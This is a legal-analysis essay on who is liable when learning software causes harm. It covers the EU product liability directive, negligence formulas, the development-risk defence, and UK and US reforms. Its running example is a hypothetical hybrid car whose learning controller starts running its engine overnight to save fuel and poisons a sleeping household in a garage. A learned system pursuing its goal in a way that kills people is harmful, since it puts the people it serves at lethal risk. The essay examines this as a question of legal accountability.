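Suppose one carmaker searches for dangerous strategies, finds the overnight engine run and fixes it badly. After a death, the relatives' lawyers can produce a document showing that the company knew. A second carmaker never searches, and can truthfully tell the court that nobody at the company had thought of it. If the court considers only what each company knew, the second does better. If the court instead asks what a reasonable company would have found, the second loses most of that advantage, but the court then needs evidence of what a proper search would have found.

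Rane therefore proposes that courts and regulators start from presumptions against using AI where its decisions could seriously harm people. A developer could rebut them with published analyses of the system's behaviour, independent tests on a representative sample of real uses, and data and code that others can check. It would also need a review before using an approved system for a different purpose. These conditions would be appropriate for a carmaker that wants its software to start using the engine at night. But they would also apply to almost every controller of a boiler or a car, so their practical effect would depend nearly entirely on how strict the requirements for rebuttal were.

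Rane says courts should also ask whether a person can override the behaviour. In recent litigation over Tesla's Autopilot, the company argued that the driver should have been paying attention and stepped in, but the jury was not convinced. A sleeping family has even less chance to intervene than a driver does.

### A formula for reasonable care

Kraus and colleagues want computers to help settle what was foreseeable. They report that makers of driverless cars currently run simulations to set limits on variables such as speed, and treat events within those limits as foreseeable. An event missing from the simulations then counts as unforeseeable. A carmaker could therefore protect itself from liability for accidents in garages by leaving garages out of its simulator.

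They propose a formula that American courts already use:

B < P × L

where B is the burden of taking a precaution, P is the probability of harm without it and L is the size of the loss. If the burden is smaller, they call the situation foreseeable and the defendant could be liable. In their example, a ball rolls into the road in front of a driverless car and a child runs after it.

| | Quiet street | Busy highway |
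|---|---|---|
| Burden of stopping suddenly (B) | 28,000 | 1,878,000 |
| Probability × loss (P × L) | 1,162,965 | 868,190 |
| Result | Foreseeable | Unforeseeable |

Stopping is far more dangerous on the highway because the vehicle behind may hit the car and kill its passengers, but that doesn't make the child any harder to predict. Lawyers generally use the formula to decide whether a defendant should have taken a precaution, and Kraus and colleagues stretch it to cover whether anyone could have foreseen the harm. The formula also can't identify a category of harm that nobody has considered, because somebody has to name a harm before estimating its probability.

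It is more useful for judging whether the carmaker took reasonable care. Suppose that 100,000 hybrids each save half a litre of petrol a night, worth 50 cents, and that their engines kill one four-person household a year. Kraus and colleagues value a fatal injury at 1,869,000, presumably dollars, so the yearly loss is about $7.5 million.

| Precaution | Yearly burden | Less than $7.5 million? |
|---|---|---|
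| Never start a parked car's engine | $18.3 million in petrol | No |
| Never start it in a closed garage, where three in ten cars spend the night | $5.5 million in petrol | Yes |
| Fit a $50 interlock that lasts ten years | $0.5 million, plus any petrol saving lost when it trips | Yes |

The company would not be negligent for rejecting the first precaution, but it would be for omitting the other two. So the outcome depends on which precaution the relatives' lawyers propose and how they describe the harm.

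On the same figures, strict liability would cost the company roughly $7.5 million a year, or $75 a car, which it could add to the price. Real awards could be several times higher, but a cost of this size would be more likely to make the company buy interlocks than stop developing hybrids. One such claim could bankrupt a small firm with a few hundred cars on the road, so Balkin's concern about innovation has more force for firms of that size.

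### The European directive on defective products

European lawmakers have dealt with most of Calo's problem directly. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) replaces a 1985 product liability law and counts software as a product. Injured people don't have to prove fault, but they do have to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused the damage.

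A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. In this test, "foreseeable" refers to how people will use the product and how other products will affect it. The relatives would not have to show that the carmaker could have foreseen a poisoning.

Courts must also consider the effect of any ability to "continue to learn or acquire new features" after the sale. According to Recital 32, in the text published by the Council of the European Union, this is because people can legitimately expect a maker to design its software to prevent hazardous behaviour. A maker whose design lets a product develop "unexpected behaviour" is therefore still liable when that behaviour hurts someone. This reasoning fits Calo's car, although recitals only guide the interpretation of a law and don't create duties themselves.

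| What the carmaker might argue | Position under the directive |
|---|---|
| The car was safe when we sold it | This usually fails if the defect comes from software that the maker still controls, and the ability to send updates counts as control |
| The owners forgot to plug it in | A court may reduce compensation if the injured person was at fault, but makers have to expect ordinary lapses of concentration |
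| The owners accepted our terms of service | No contract can limit the maker's liability to an injured person |
| Nobody can show why the software did this | A court can order the maker to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect or a causal link in difficult cases |
| Nobody could have discovered the defect | This may succeed, depending on what science and engineering knew at the time |

The presumption for difficult cases answers much of McDonald's letter. It applies when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a defect, or its role in the harm, is likely. The claimant does not have to explain how the AI system works, but the maker can try to rebut the presumption. A court must also presume a defect if the maker fails to disclose required evidence, or if an "obvious malfunction" caused the damage. The malfunction rule might not help the relatives,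 because every part of the car did what its engineers built it to do.

Learning can even make a car legally new. The European Union explains in recital 40 that if continuous learning substantially modifies a product, the law should treat the product as placed on the market at the time of the change. Unless other safety rules set a different threshold, a modification is substantial if it meets two conditions:

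- It changes the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way that the maker's initial risk assessment did not foresee.
- It creates a new hazard, changes the nature of the hazard or increases the risk.

The designers' lack of foresight, which protects the company in Calo's argument, helps to meet the first condition here. The modified car would get a new ten-year period for claims. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* adds that a substantial modification may bring an older product under the new law, so the law could cover a car sold in 2025 that learned a dangerous habit in 2027. However, a court might decide that charging a battery at night doesn't change a hybrid's performance or purpose enough to count as a substantial modification.

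### The development-risk defence

Foreseeability also matters in one of the carmaker's defences. A maker escapes liability if it proves that the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. Izquierdo Grau calls this defence one of the pillars of product liability law in *Development Risks Defence in the Digital Age*.

The defense requires more than showing that the designers never thought of carbon monoxide. Courts look at the most advanced knowledge accessible to anyone, not at what the company knew. The danger of exhaust in garages is common knowledge, so the carmaker should lose.

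The company's lawyers could still try to define the defect more narrowly, as the habit that one car learned in one garage, and argue that no known method could have found it. But if the defect is the lack of any rule against running the engine indoors, engineers could have discovered it before the first sale. Recital 32 supports this broader reading, because it states that makers should design software to prevent hazardous behaviour, whatever the software learns. No court has yet had to choose between the two readings.

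The defence also becomes weaker with time. It depends on what could have been discovered when the product was sold or while the maker still controlled it, and a carmaker that can send updates may keep control for years. If an alarm goes off in one house and the report becomes public, the company will struggle to claim a year later that nobody could have discovered the problem. Calo's 2015 article mentions a similar idea in the law on dogs, where an owner may be responsible the second time a dog bites.

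Member states can also remove the defence. They may keep existing rules that make companies liable for undiscoverable defects if they notify the European Commission by 9 December 2026. They may introduce new ones only for specific types of product, and only if the rules are proportionate and serve the public interest. Claims by two families poisoned in the same way could therefore have different outcomes in different countries.

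### When the new rules start

As first published, the directive applied to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, while the old law continued for products placed on the market before that date. A car first sold on 9 December would have fallen under neither. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) closed the gap in May 2026 by changing the wording to "after 8 December 2026". Some law firms' summaries still give the earlier wording, including Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026). That summary also points out that the old and new regimes will run side by side. Two identical hybrids sold a week apart could therefore fall under different laws.

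A directive also needs national legislation. According to Jones Day, ten countries had published drafts by June 2026, including Germany, Poland and the Netherlands, but only Hungary had adopted its law. The drafts differed in places, although the directive leaves countries little freedom to depart from it. Five days before the deadline, Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported that the Irish government expected to be on time but had not published a draft.

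Delay matters because people generally can't sue a private company under a directive alone. National courts have to interpret their existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, but a family in a country that missed the deadline could face years of argument over how far the courts can go.

The European Commission also proposed a separate directive on AI liability but withdrew it in the second half of 2025 (Micallef Grimaud, 2026, *The EU's Approach To AI Liability*). Claims outside product liability therefore still depend mainly on each country's own law.

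### Safety duties before anyone is hurt

Liability law compensates people after an injury, while product-safety law tries to prevent it. Three European regulations contain rules for products that learn.

| Regulation | Applies from | What it requires for products that learn |
|---|---|---|
| General Product Safety Regulation | 13 December 2024 | Assessments of a product's safety must take account of its evolving, learning and predictive functions where relevant |
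| Machinery Regulation | 20 January 2027 | Self-evolving control systems must keep the machine within its defined task and movement space, and people must always be able to correct it |
| AI Act, duties for high-risk systems | 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products | Providers must manage risks throughout the system's life and monitor it after the sale |

The General Product Safety Regulation covers consumer products other than food. Mondaq's *Navigating the Evolving Product Liability Landscape* describes it as preventive, in contrast to the directive on compensation. The regulation mainly fills gaps left by more specific laws, such as those on vehicles and gas appliances.

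The Machinery Regulation excludes ordinary cars but could cover a large ventilation fan or an industrial chiller. Makers must assess the hazards they can foresee from the ways a machine's behaviour is intended to evolve. An independent body must assess any learning component that performs a safety function.

The AI Act's later dates come from an amendment that took effect in July 2026, according to the National Law Review. For systems that keep learning, the act lets a provider plan changes in advance and have them assessed together with the original system. The FDA has a similar scheme for medical devices. A learned controller in a gas boiler could count as high-risk if its failure would endanger people. These duties largely don't apply to cars, because the act leaves them to the law on vehicle approval.

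All three regulations rely heavily on what makers can reasonably foresee about a product's use or risks. They can make a company look harder for hazards, but they can't make it assess one that a reasonable search would miss. They also support claims under the liability directive. If a maker breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred, a court must presume the product was defective unless the maker proves otherwise.

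### Proposals in Britain and the United States

Britain is considering a similar reform. On 8 October 2026 the Law Commission of England and Wales, which advises the government on changing the law, proposed treating software and AI systems as products under the strict liability regime. Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) says the consultation runs until 14 January 2027 and the commission expects to report in late 2027. The government will then decide whether to legislate. The change would matter most for software sold separately, because the Consumer Protection Act 1987 already treats a car as a product. The act also has a development-risk defence, so a British carmaker could argue that nobody could have discovered the defect.

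In the United States, product liability is mostly state law. Many courts draw on a later *Restatement*, published in 1998, which calls a design defective if a reasonable alternative could have reduced its "foreseeable risks of harm". Calo's question therefore remains open there. The relatives would have to persuade a court to describe the risk as exhaust in a garage.

In September 2025, Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would classify AI systems as products and allow people to bring product liability claims over them in federal court. The act would settle less than it seems to for the household in the garage, because nobody disputes that a car is a product.
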